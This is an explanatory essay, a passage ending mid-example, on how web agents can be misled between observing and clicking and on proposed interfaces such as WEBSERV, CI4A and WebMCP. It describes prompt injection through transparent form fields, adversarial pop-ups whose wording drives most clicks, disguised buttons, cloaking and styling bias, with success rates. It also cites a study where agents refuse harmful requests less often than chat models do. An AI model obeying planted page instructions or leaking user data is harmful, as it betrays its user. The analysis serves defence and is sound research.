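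The first is a local freeze. The browser would stop scripts from changing the DOM, moving things or adding overlays in a small region, such as the area around the Buy button. The rest of the page would keep running. The harness would check the region, click, and lift the freeze. This would take only a moment because the model would already have finished thinking.

The second is an action with a precondition. The harness would send the browser the click with a description of what must still be true, such as the button's identity, position and selected attributes. The browser would click only if the description still matched. Otherwise it would return an error explaining the failure, and the agent would look again. Web servers already support something similar through the If-Match request header, which tells the server to make a change only if the stored version is the one the sender expects.

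The harness should fill in the precondition instead of leaving it to the model. When Zheng and colleagues let models state which version of a record they had read, 4.9% of the decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong version number happened to match the changed record. When the harness supplied the version it had recorded, there were no unsafe writes.

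Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, has a check of this kind for agents built into the browser. It stores the page content from the last observation, validates each action against it, and ends the request if the validation fails. For a click by coordinate, Chromium compares the frame at that position with the frame in the last observation. The check should therefore fail if an advert from another site has moved under the click. The two-kettle button is in the same frame as the Buy button, so telling them apart requires comparing the elements themselves. According to a comment in Debian's archived copy of *page_tool.cc*, which is part of this code, the check can't run if there is no earlier observation. It is unclear whether a page's scripts can still run between the validation and the click.

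Preconditions can catch errors unrelated to timing. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026), a study of defects in agents' software, attributes 26.3% of failures to screen information that was nonexistent, outdated or not tied to the right target. In one case, the phone agent AppAgent tried to tap element 70 on a screen with only 66 elements. A precondition requiring the element to exist would have stopped the tap before the tool crashed.

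Neither a freeze nor a precondition about the page helps if the price changes only on the shop's server. The server would have to enforce the £30 limit, but a dishonest shop controls its own server.

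## Pages that mislead the agent or hide things from its user

A dishonest shop's page can already be misleading when the agent first looks at it, without changing while the agent is thinking. The agent then chooses the wrong action but has reason to think it is right. Checking the page again just before the click doesn't help, because nothing has changed.

There are three cases, which the kettle page can illustrate:

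| Case | On the kettle page |
|---|---|
| The agent reads something that a person can't see | A transparent field next to the address box has a label telling the agent to type the address there |
| Both can see it, but only the agent obeys | A pop-up tells visitors to click it to buy the blue kettle. A shopper ignores it and the agent clicks |
| A control looks like one thing and does another | A button labelled "Continue" downloads a file |

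Prompt injection is planted text that a model follows as if its user had written it. The hidden label and the pop-up are both examples, but the text can also arrive in an email or a document, without a misleading screen. The agent has its own reason to click the "Continue" button, which isn't prompt injection, so a defence that removed every planted instruction would leave the button in place.

### Form fields that only the agent receives

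In the environmental injection attack, a compromised website adds a transparent form field near a real one. A label in the page's code marks it as the right place for a personal detail, such as a name or an email address. After the agent types the detail there, the site sends it to the attacker and removes the field, and the agent carries on with its task. *EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested the attack on 177 steps from recorded web tasks in which an agent had to enter such a detail.

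With GPT-4V as its model, the agent typed the detail into the wrong field in 70% of steps under the most successful of 24 combinations of design and placement. Averaged over placements, the three designs succeeded 38% to 45% of the time. Fields close to the real one worked best, and those at the very bottom of the page rarely worked.

Liao and colleagues also tried to get the agent, SeeAct, to type out the user's entire request, but the invisible fields never made it do so, because SeeAct chooses each action in two steps. It first gives the model only the screenshot and asks it to describe the next action, for example "type the recipient's name". It then adds the page's HTML and asks which element to use. A transparent field doesn't appear in the screenshot, so the model still decided to type a name, though the field could affect where it typed the name in the second step.

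When the researchers made the planted text faintly visible, it could influence both decisions, and GPT-4V typed out the full request in up to 16% of steps. The two open models they tested still never typed it out, probably because they were worse at reading text in images.

The 16% is arguably more worrying than the 70%. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised site can already use ordinary means to steal whatever anyone types into its real fields. But a shopper never types "buy the blue kettle if it costs less than £30" into the shop's page, and a shop that learned this limit could charge £29.99.

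The attack was hard to notice because VirusTotal flagged none of the altered pages and the agent usually continued its task normally. Three warnings in the agent's instructions made almost no difference, perhaps because the planted label looks like ordinary guidance on a form. The experiments used saved pages and models that are well out of date, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents.

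### How people hide text in practice

Real websites also contain hidden instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched for planted prompts and classified how they were hidden. It counted 2,397 cases of text in nearly the same colour as its background and 1,358 of extremely small text, but only 20 of transparent text, the method used in *EIA*. The first count probably includes some text that people can read, because the study counted any text below the minimum contrast that accessibility guidelines recommend.

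Hidden text can reach an agent through a screenshot too. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) describes a phone attack in which an app overlays the screen with text too faint for a person to notice. A model that works from the screenshot's pixels can still read it.

A site can also send agents a different page from the one it sends people, which researchers call cloaking. A user who opened the page to check on the agent would find nothing wrong. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) tests for this by fetching a page both as an agent and as an ordinary browser. It counts a sentence as cloaking only if the sentence is missing from every copy the browser received.

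### Pop-ups that agents obey

An ordinary pop-up gets in the agent's way, while an adversarial one tries to attract its click. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, designed pop-ups that an experienced person would recognise as suspicious and ignore. They tested five models from 2024 on 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that depend on images. Some agents received only screenshots. Others received screenshots with numbered controls, along with the accessibility tree:

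| Test | Steps on which the agent clicked the pop-up | Tasks completed without pop-ups | Tasks completed with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, screenshots only | 80–100% | 6–22% | 0–6% |
| OSWorld, numbered controls | 89–95% | 6–58% | 2–10% |
| VisualWebArena, numbered controls | 62–78% | 49–64% | 43–49% |

Agents lost fewer tasks on VisualWebArena partly because many of those tasks take only a few steps. The task scores also understate the damage, because clicking a pop-up did nothing in these tests. On a real page, one click might lead to a harmful download or another site.

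Each pop-up had four elements, and the researchers weakened them one at a time. They used GPT-4 Turbo for OSWorld and GPT-4o for VisualWebArena. The last three columns give the share of steps on which the agent clicked, before and after the change:

| Element | Weaker version | OSWorld, screenshots | OSWorld, numbered | VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention hook, a short summary of the user's request | A guess at the request, based on the screen | 93% → 54% | 92% → 34% | 62% → 8% |
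| Instruction to click at a stated place | "Click here" | 93% → 11% | 92% → 73% | 62% → 58% |
| Information banner, made to look like an "OK" button | "Advertisement" | 93% → 67% | 92% → 78% | 62% → 57% |
| Description in the accessibility tree | None | not applicable | 92% → 68% | 62% → 43% |

The first row matters most for judging the danger, because the attacker in the main tests knew what the user had asked for, which a real advertiser usually wouldn't. When the attacker had to guess, the attack was much weaker, though still dangerous on OSWorld. Agents clicked blank pop-ups on fewer than 4% of steps, so they were responding to the words and not just to the pop-up itself.

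Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups had almost no effect on how often it clicked them. Also telling it to ignore instructions to click reduced the screenshot agent's clicks on OSWorld from 93% to 52% of steps, but made hardly any difference on VisualWebArena. Repeating the warning at every step reduced the rate to 5.9%. The agent still clicked a pop-up at least once in 32% of tasks, because a small risk at each step adds up. A slight change to the pop-up's wording raised the share of tasks to 44%.

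Reading the agent's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal the attack either. In one run, the agent correctly wrote that it would click the "From" field on an airline's website, but it gave coordinates that pointed to the pop-up. A program that checked only the stated reason would have approved the click.

### The same attack on newer models

Newer models from the large American developers resist pop-ups far better. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ANGLER*, tested eight models on nine simulated websites, giving each agent a screenshot and the accessibility tree. Their attacker adjusted its pop-ups according to how earlier attempts had gone. An attack succeeded only if it made an unauthorised change, such as sending a message, that was still in place at the end:

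| Model | Clicked the pop-up's button | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 14.0% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 63.1% | 37.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

These percentages count whole runs instead of steps, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2025 results. But both studies tested GPT-4o, and it was still easy to mislead, which suggests that the improvement comes from the models rather than an easier test. The improvement also weakens *EIA*'s conclusion that more capable models are more vulnerable. That may have been true when attacks failed mainly because models couldn't read and follow the planted text.

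The low figures might be higher with a stronger attacker, since a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, wrote the attacks within a fixed set of templates. When the attacker instead added text to the user's own request, the attack succeeded in 32.5% of runs against GPT-6.1 Sol and 39.8% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. Both models' resistance seems limited to instructions planted in pages.

### Buttons that don't do what they seem to do

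A pop-up can also mislead without giving a suspicious instruction. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built pages with ordinary-looking notices, such as a request to sign in. The button led to the attacker's page or file, but its destination appeared only in the HTML. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, did what the attacker wanted in about 90% of runs.

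Giving the agent a list of the page's elements along with screenshots made little difference. The list included each element's role and label but not the address behind it, so the agent couldn't tell where the button led. This is a coverage mismatch, in which the click affects something the agent can't identify. A person could miss it too, but in an ordinary browser they can usually hover over a link to see its address.

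The 90% figure is probably higher because of the test's design. Each page was a picture of a real website with a one-button pop-up on top, so the agent had little else to click, whereas a real page usually offers a way to close the notice. The study also tested only fairly small open models, so it doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 would click.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retested the 2025 study's instruction to ignore pop-ups, and the attack succeeded slightly more often with it than without it. Most other defences also did little. *SnapGuard* (2026), a detector that receives only the screenshot, reduced the attack success rate to between 16% and 24%. But nearly all its alarms came from a check of the image's visual complexity, which the test pages happened to trigger because they had plain borders. When the attacker could adapt each page to the detector, about 80% of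 attacks succeeded.

### Styling that changes the agent's choice

A page can influence an agent without hiding anything or making a false claim. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed only the appearance of one item on pages listing laptops, headphones, hotels and news articles. They tested 48 harmless variations with four agents, running each variation 50 times on each page.

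A coloured background raised the item's share of clicks by 11.7 percentage points on average. With an orange background, OpenAI's agent chose the item 49.6% of the time, compared with 36.4% for the original. Making the item larger also increased clicks, while moving it to a sidebar reduced its share to 5.5%. Blurring the item's picture had little effect, but blurring the whole box, including the text, substantially reduced clicks, so the agents probably relied more on the text than on the picture.

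Yu and colleagues conclude that fonts and text colour have only minor effects, which is true of the agents taken together but not of every agent. For UI-TARS-7B, the five most effective variations all changed the font or text size, and the largest text raised the item's share from 25.6% to 40.9%. A seller who knew which agent was visiting could style the item to influence that agent.

People also notice bright colours, large items and the top of a page, so these agents aren't unusually easy to influence. But a shop could use these features to steer agents towards its most profitable kettle without including anything that a detector of malicious content would flag. Styling should matter less when the user's request has one right answer, such as the cheapest blue kettle.

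### Does observing a page make a model less careful?

All these attacks work through what the agent observes. Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, asked whether turning a chat model into an agent also weakens its own judgment. Their pages weren't deceptive. Instead, the user made a harmful request, such as asking for a phishing email, and the researchers measured how often the model clearly refused. They added the parts of a web agent to GPT-4o one at a time:

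| Version | Clear refusals |
|---|---|
| Chat model | 100% |
| With the user's goal in the system prompt | 93.3% |
| Also choosing actions one step at a time | 73.3% |
| Also receiving the page and a history of its actions | 53.3% |

The system prompt holds a model's standing instructions, and developers don't usually put the user's request there. The last part, which the researchers call the event stream, lowered refusals by 20 percentage points. It combines observations of the page with the agent's history and makes the input much longer, so the study can't show which of these caused the drop. The tests used ten requests, each tried three times, so 20 points is a difference of only six trials out of 30.

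Another comparison is stronger evidence that the page itself matters. When the complete agent received the same requests on real websites instead of mock-ups, clear refusals fell from 53.3% to 10.0%. It still completed fewer of the harmful tasks, 3.3% compared with 33.3% on the mock-ups, because the real sites were harder to use. Chiang and colleagues suggest that complex pages make it harder for the model to recognise a harmful request. This is a different weakness from believing a false page, but an agent with both would be less likely to stop when a page leads it somewhere dangerous.

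### Are two channels safer than one?

Many agents receive both a screenshot and text from the page. It is natural to think that this makes them harder to deceive, because a false element would have to get past both. The argument needs two assumptions:

1. The agent acts on something only if the image and the text both support it.
2. An attacker who can falsify one of them can't easily falsify the other.

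The second assumption is usually false on the web, because the browser produces both the screenshot and the accessibility tree from the same DOM. Adding one element to the DOM puts it in both, so the two agree without independently confirming each other.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, tested the first assumption. An open model, Gemma-3-27B, performed small web tasks while holding invented personal data, and a second copy of the model altered the pages to make the first reveal the data. The attacker always produced the same kind of alteration, but the researchers controlled which version of the page reached the agent:

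| What the attack altered | Personal data revealed | Task completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | not applicable | 36.9% |
| Text only | 24.1% | 15.9% |
| Screenshot only | 34.4% | 15.6% |
| Both | 35.7% | 15.8% |

If the agent had acted only when both channels misled it, and they had failed independently, the attack on both would have succeeded about

$$0.241 \times 0.344 \approx 8.3\%$$

of the time. It succeeded more than four times as often. The agent also revealed data when one channel was clean, so the clean channel often failed to stop it. If either channel had been enough on its own and they had failed independently, the combined rate would have been

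$$1 - (1 - 0.241)(1 - 0.344) \approx 50.2\%$$

The actual figure, 35.7%, is almost the same as for the screenshot alone, so the text and image attacks seem to have succeeded largely on the same runs. Liu and colleagues suggest that images were more effective because safety training has concentrated on text. That explanation is plausible, but they tested only one model here.

A second channel can still help if the agent uses it for a separate purpose. SeeAct used the screenshot alone to decide what to type, so an invisible field couldn't change that decision. An agent that puts the screenshot and the text into one prompt lacks this separation, so the model can act on whichever is more persuasive.

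### Training against an attacker

Liu and colleagues went on to train a smaller model, Gemma-3-12B, to resist attacks on both channels. The training has three stages:

1. **Imitation.** The small model learns from successful runs by the 27-billion-parameter model, both as an agent and as an attacker.
2. **Staying on task.** A model that receives both the clean and the altered page writes reasoning that leads to the correct action and never mentions the attack. The small model learns to produce that reasoning from the altered page alone.
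3. **Self-play.** The small model plays both sides, and reinforcement learning improves each one.

The rewards in the last stage discourage an agent that stays safe by doing nothing:

| Outcome | Agent | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, data safe | +1 | −1 |
| Task failed, data safe | −1 | −1 |
| Data revealed | −1 | +1 |

The researchers call this a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, but in the middle row both sides lose. This is a sensible choice because it prevents the agent from earning a reward simply by refusing to act.

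They tested the result on small tasks that they had left out of training and on tasks from VisualWebArena, with the larger model as the attacker:

| Version | Small tasks: data revealed | Small tasks: completed | VisualWebArena: data revealed | VisualWebArena: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Security warning only | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Training only | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
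| Training and warning | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

Training roughly halved the leaks, but a simple warning reduced them further. Liu and colleagues reply that the warning makes the agent too cautious to finish its work, but their evidence is weak. With the warning, completion on VisualWebArena fell from 6.2% to 3.1%, a difference of only about three tasks out of roughly 100, while completion on the small tasks rose slightly. The better argument for training is that the trained model completed far more of the small tasks, with or without the warning.

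Most of the safety gain on VisualWebArena came from the third stage, self-play, which cut leaks from 36.7% to 21.4%. The work covers only attacks that try to extract personal data, and even the trained agent completed only about one in ten of the VisualWebArena tasks.

### What each defence depends on

The main defences protect against different kinds of deception:

| Defence | Hidden text | Visible instruction | Button with a misleading label |
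|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out invisible content | Can remove it | No effect | No effect |
| Comparing the screenshot with the DOM | Can find the difference | They agree | Helps only if it includes the destination |
| Training on attacks | Helps if training included similar attacks | Same | Same |
| Treating page text as data | Can't add a step to the plan | Can't add a step to the plan | Can still attract a planned click |

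**Filtering** requires a program to determine what a person can see. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) compares each element's styling with the DOM to find hidden text, but its prototype mainly looks for transparent and very small text. It would probably miss text that matches its background, the most common of the three methods in the counts above. Filters also can't remove everything invisible, because such content is often needed. Liao and colleagues point out that legitimate elements may start transparent and then fade in. Agents also use invisible screen-reader labels to identify buttons.

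Hidden text is also common. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found it in 4.9 million (3.4%) of 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub. Nearly all of it was in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display. Much of this text is presumably innocent, such as notes to contributors in a template, so a filter that flagged all hidden text would probably raise many false alarms.

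Comparing channels, such as the DOM and the screenshot, exposes an attack only if the attacker leaves them inconsistent. A transparent field, for example, appears in the DOM but not in the screenshot. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an advert that looks like a cookie notice and is also labelled as one in the DOM, so the comparison finds no mismatch. The paper also considers having a second model check the first one's answer. This relies on the two models making different mistakes, and the paper shows that an attacker can alter an advert's pixels so that the second model accepts the first one's answer.

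**Training** depends on future attacks resembling those in the training data, and on the model learning to recognise deception instead of the format it appears in. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained a detector on their own pages, and it stopped every attack in their standard test. But it raised false alarms on 39% to 77% of similar pages with legitimate notices, up from about 1%. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general, which would make it unusable on the web, where consent banners are common.

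**Treating page text as data** means the agent does not follow instructions it finds on the page. In Foerster and colleagues' system, one model writes a complete plan before the system reads the screen. For the kettle, the plan might be to close any cookie notice, find the price, and click "Buy" if it is at most £30. A separate model then reads the screen and returns only the information the plan needs, such as a price or a position. A pop-up telling the agent to email somebody has no effect because the plan does not include sending an email.

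This protection depends on the planner foreseeing what the page might do. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for agents that call functions. Roughly half of each plan covered situations that didn't arise. On OSWorld, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of the strongest models, though it improved some small open models by up to 19%.

It also doesn't make the separate model's answers true. If the plan says to close any cookie notice, the agent may click an advert disguised as one and end up on another site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among steps that the plan already allows. The system can guarantee that the agent clicks only when the plan says so, but it can't guarantee what the click will do.

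## Interfaces built so that observation and action match

A click doesn't include the user's £30 limit or anything else about what the agent meant to do, so some researchers and browser makers want to change the interface instead of the agent. An ideal interface would meet three conditions:

- **Coverage.** Everything the agent's actions could change, and whose change would matter to somebody, appears in the observation under a name. Everything the task needs appears there too, and the agent can operate it.
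- **Stable names.** Every action refers to its target by name, and a name never passes from one thing to another.
- **Reports.** Every action returns what changed, or the reason nothing did.

For a name n that the agent received in state s_c and uses in state s_u, the condition on names is

$$\mathrm{Bind}(n, s_u) = \mathrm{Bind}(n, s_c), \quad \text{or the action returns an error}$$

Meeting the coverage condition would remove both kinds of coverage mismatch, and stable names would have prevented the click that ordered two kettles. But even an interface that met all three conditions wouldn't stop the agent from buying after a price rise.

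### WEBSERV: named controls and a page that has settled

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WEBSERV*, describe a system for testing and training web agents that needs no help from the website. A step works like this:

1. The harness reads the DOM, discards scripts and invisible elements, and collapses containers that hold only other containers.
2. It marks the elements a person could click, such as buttons, links and anything that turns the pointer into a hand. It also records which elements respond to hovering and what each form field contains.
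3. It names each of these elements after its visible text and the elements around it. The Buy button might become `kettle.buy`. If two names would be the same, it adds a number.
4. The model returns an action with a name, such as "click `kettle.buy`".
5. The harness checks that the element is still usable, scrolls to it and clicks it.
6. It waits until the page has had no network requests in progress for a set time, such as half a second, and then reads the page again. If the page never settles, the agent receives an error.

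The last step waits for the page's requests to finish, instead of using the usual fixed wait, which can end while search results are still loading. It only tracks requests, so it would miss a carousel that changes on a timer, and a page that constantly fetches new prices might never settle. The step also ends before the model starts thinking, so the page can still change before the model acts.

The researchers used 110 tasks from WebArena's shop, shop-administration and GitLab sites. They report each site separately, and the combined results are:

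| Model | Original WebArena interface | WEBSERV | WEBSERV without marks on clickable elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.6% | 29.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 12.7% | not reported |
| OpenAI o3 | 40.9% | 43.6% | not reported |
| GPT-5 | not reported | 47.3% | 34.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | not reported | 50.0% | 40.9% |

GPT-4o completed 17 more tasks with WEBSERV, but lost 16 of them when the harness stopped marking which elements were clickable. The marks therefore seem to matter much more than the names or the wait, neither of which Lu and colleagues tested separately. Stable names may have helped little because WebArena's sites rarely change by themselves. The figures for the original interface also come from another team's paper, and o3 completed only three more tasks with WEBSERV.

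Legal restrictions prevented testing WEBSERV on live commercial sites. Its text version of a page also loses the layout, so products in a grid become a plain list. Adding a screenshot made little difference. Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed two more tasks with the screenshot, and Claude 4 Sonnet completed one fewer.

### CI4A: components that describe themselves

WEBSERV must infer what an element does from its appearance and code. In CI4A, the page's components provide that information. Qiu and colleagues modified 23 components of Ant Design, a popular library of ready-made menus, tables, date pickers and similar controls. Each modified component gives the agent its current data, the operations it supports and the rules for those operations' inputs. For example, a date picker offers a `setValue` operation and describes the date format it accepts.

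When a component appears on the page, it adds itself to a registry under a unique identifier, and its entry is deleted when the page removes it. The harness replaces the component's part of the DOM with a description of the component. When the agent calls an operation, the registry first checks that the component still exists and is enabled, and that the input is valid. If any check fails, the agent gets an error that identifies the problem. The agent can still click and type where no operation fits.

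The benefit is clearest on complicated controls. To choose a district from a chain of menus, an ordinary agent has to open the province and then the city before it can see the districts. An agent using CI4A receives all the options at once. The average number of steps fell from 4.2 to 1.1, and accuracy rose from 74% to 100%. Over all 182 tasks, the CI4A agent averaged 4.7 steps, compared with 10.4 for AgentOccam with screenshots. It completed 74.3% of the longest tasks, while the other agents averaged 37.2%.

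The CI4A agent also plans and reviews its work in its own way, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the interface. A comparison between two versions of the agent is better evidence of what it should observe. Both received component descriptions, but the version that also received page text completed 75.3% of the tasks, while the version that also received a numbered screenshot completed 86.3%, about 20 tasks more. The agent still benefited from seeing the page even though it had precise operations.

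CI4A covers what happens inside a component but not what the site does with the result. An operation that submits the kettle order can represent the form exactly but leave out the monthly charge for a protection plan. If a component has no handler for an operation, the software changes the component's internal data directly, and the rest of the page might not respond as it would to a person's click. The approach also requires websites to use the modified library. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents could add similar descriptions to other sites as they visit them, but haven't built this.

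### Shortening the page without losing its controls

Schiepanski and Piël's algorithm, D2Snap, addresses the danger that a harness removes something essential when it shortens a page. *Region4Web* summarises regions of a page, whereas D2Snap produces a smaller DOM and treats each kind of content differently:

- It merges containers, so the page has fewer levels of nesting.
- It turns headings, tables and other formatting into Markdown, a compact text notation.
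- It deletes the sentences that a ranking algorithm finds least relevant.
- It keeps an element's attributes, such as a link's address, only if they score above a threshold. GPT-4o supplied the scores in advance.
- It keeps every button, link and form field.

The agent can therefore still name any of these controls by a selector, such as `#buy`. The version that scored 67% in the test described earlier had removed all the nesting. Versions that kept some of it scored up to 73%, a difference of only about three of the 52 pages, but needed 17,000 to 24,000 tokens per page instead of about 7,000. The unshortened DOM, cut off after 8,192 tokens, scored 38%, so the score depends heavily on how a harness shortens the page.

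D2Snap can keep a control while removing information the agent needs about it. GPT-4o gave the `checked` attribute, which marks a box as ticked by default, a score of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.6, one of the settings that Schiepanski and Piël tested, the agent would receive the protection plan's checkbox without its tick. The shortening would then cause the agent to buy a plan that appeared unselected. D2Snap also drops canvases, and it can't read frames from other websites.

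| Design | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| WEBSERV | Clicks on things that aren't controls, readings of half-loaded pages, clicks that miss a button because it moved | Missing layout, effects the page doesn't show |
| CI4A | Hidden options, unknown input rules, operations on components that have gone | Effects outside the component, sites without the library |
| D2Snap | Controls lost when the harness shortens a page | Deleted text and attributes, canvases, frames from other sites |

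### A web interface for agents

All of these designs start from a page made for people. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) argues that websites should offer agents an interface of their own. It estimates that a 20-step task with GPT-4.1 would cost about $40 if the agent read the full DOM, at a million tokens a page. Existing website APIs are more compact, but they support fewer actions than the page, and an agent with a powerful access key might bypass a password prompt meant to protect the user.

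They call their alternative an Agentic Web Interface. It should be standardised, safe, cheap to host, easy for developers to maintain and under the user's control, and it should send agents only the information they need. They suggest several features:

- The same high-level actions would work on every site.
- Each agent would have its own permissions, and the site would ask the user before a destructive action.
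- The site would send small versions of images first, and larger ones only if needed.
- Agents would wait in a queue so that they don't slow the site down for people.
- Actions in the agent's interface would also appear on the ordinary page, so a person could follow them.

Lù and colleagues deliberately offer no prototype, so nobody can test how well these aims fit together. They explain why the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which AI applications widely use to call outside functions, isn't enough. MCP doesn't standardise the functions themselves, so one server may require an owner and a repository to fetch a file, while another requires a project number. They also argue that MCP doesn't keep track of a page's state, so an agent that has received a list of shoes has to request the whole list again to get it sorted by price.

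### WebMCP

WebMCP, the proposed standard for publishing functions that agents can call, is a smaller step in the same direction. Under the Web Machine Learning Community Group's specification, *WebMCP*, a site's script registers each function with a name, a plain-language description and the code to run. The script can add a schema, which lists the inputs and their types, and a hint that the function only reads data. The function's code can also ask the user to confirm an action. Chrome for Developers (2026) also describes a simpler method, in which the site adds labels to an existing form and the browser turns it into a function.

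WebMCP meets only part of the ideal. The agent learns about the functions a site declares and has to click for everything else. A function's schema constrains its inputs, but its effects are stated only in its description, and its code can return anything. The standard doesn't require the function to report what changed.

The specification is a draft by a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the web's main standards body. It isn't a W3C standard or on the path to becoming one. In an April 2026 copy, the section on security and privacy was empty, and the section on labelled forms hadn't been written yet.

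Browser support for WebMCP is also provisional. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) planned an origin trial, which lets websites sign up to use an unfinished feature. The trial would run from Chrome 149 to 156, with a general release estimated for Chrome 157. In June, WebDX's *document.modelContext*, a page that tracks browser support, listed no browser that offered WebMCP by default. Chrome's documentation still described it as a trial on October 7, 2026, and Microsoft's *WebMCP* page lists Edge's trial as expiring on November 17.

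Nine companies, including Expedia, Booking.com, Shopify and Target, were experimenting with WebMCP, according to Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026). Before the trial, WebMCP's share of page loads rounded to zero. Despite this interest, an agent can't yet expect to find WebMCP on a given site.

### The dispute over WebMCP

The team behind WebKit, Safari's browser engine, formally opposed WebMCP in June 2026. Its main argument, quoted in Grigsby's *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (2026), is that if an agent can't tell what a page's controls do, the site should fix its HTML and accessibility labels, which would also help people who use screen readers. The team also pointed out that the agent still has to choose a function by its description. According to the specification, quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*,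 there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior."

Farolino (2026), who works on WebMCP at Google, replies that better labels haven't been enough elsewhere. Mac applications are known for good accessibility, yet Apple's Siri operates them through declared functions. He cites independent tests in which function calls were 3 to 8 times cheaper and 4 to 5 times faster than operating the page. He reports that Google and Microsoft found WebMCP much better for users, but gives no figures.

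The two sides also disagree about security. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), a record of discussions by the W3C's architecture group, includes a warning that WebMCP would standardise security and privacy holes with no known solution. Farolino answered that agents can already type personal details into the wrong site through an ordinary form, so the problem has to be fixed in the agents. Blocking WebMCP wouldn't remove those risks, but adding functions could increase them, since a function can let an agent take a powerful action with a single call. The architecture group had no formal position as of August 6. Mozilla's view was also unsettled. In June one of its reviewers proposed a neutral position, while Farolino wrote in August that Mozilla supported functions registered by scripts.

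### Clicking compared with calling functions

Jia and colleagues ran the same agents with and without functions on 361 desktop tasks from OSWorld. In one condition, the agent had only the mouse and keyboard. In the other, it could also call functions at any step, from a set of 158 that covered seven applications, such as a spreadsheet and a code editor. The harness offered only functions relevant to the application in use. The researchers ran each condition three times. With up to 50 steps per task, the averages were:

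| Agent | Success, clicking only | Success, with functions | Steps, clicking only | Steps, with functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 30.5 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | 23.8 | 23.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 | 20.1 |
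| Agent-S2.5 (o3 with a separate grounding model) | 47.1% | 49.5% | 20.2 | 17.0 |

Functions raised every agent's success rate, but the gain depended heavily on how well the agent could click. o3 gained 12.4 percentage points on its own but only 2.4 in Agent-S2.5, where another model located its targets. This suggests that much of the benefit came from avoiding errors in locating targets, although Agent-S2.5 differs from plain o3 in other ways. Current models locate targets far better, so functions may now add less to their success rates on similar tasks.

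The study may also overstate how much functions help. OpenAI o3 wrote 72 of the 264 candidate functions by solving the benchmark's own tasks. The researchers removed those that suited only one task, but the rest could still fit the benchmark better than a real application's functions would. The researchers didn't test functions alone, so it's unclear how an agent would do without a mouse.

Adding functions didn't always help. When Gemini was given all 158 at once, its success rate with a 15-step limit fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. Tasks that needed several functions were also hard. Claude completed only 16.7% of those that needed four, but that was still better than the 0% it completed by clicking.

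Jia and colleagues conclude from a "tool invocation rate" of at most 36.3% that agents seldom use functions. But that measure counts only tasks the agent completed, so it can't exceed the success rate. Claude used functions in about 83% (35.3 out of 42.4) of the tasks it completed where they could save effort, so its main problem was failing tasks rather than ignoring functions.

### What functions can't replace

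Screenshots work with any software that draws to a screen, and developers don't have to prepare anything. They also show the agent roughly what its user would see, so they are useful for checking the results that a site's functions return. For example, a function might return a success message while the page displays an error.

Each site decides which functions to declare. A shop may declare `search` but not `cancel_order`, because it has no interest in making cancellation easy. A function's description can also be false from the start, or go out of date when a developer changes the code but forgets the text. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to mark important actions, such as purchases, so that the browser can ask the user first, but a dishonest shop could leave the mark out.

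Buttons, like functions, can have false labels, but a user who watches an agent fill in a form may notice a mistake. Google's two accounts of WebMCP differ somewhat on whether the user can watch. Chrome's documentation describes functions as running visibly on the page, while the Google I/O announcement describes an agent that queries a site's servers directly, so the user no longer watches it click through forms. Farolino mentions that WebMCP could also support work in the background, in which case the user would depend on what the function reports.

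For reading and browsing, better page descriptions may be enough, and they would help disabled users, as WebKit's team argues. The case for functions is strongest when an action commits the user to something, because a function call can include conditions that a click can't.

### A purchase with a price limit

Suppose the kettle shop declares a function for buying, and the agent calls it like this:

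`buy_item(item="K204", quantity=1, max_total=30, extras=[])`

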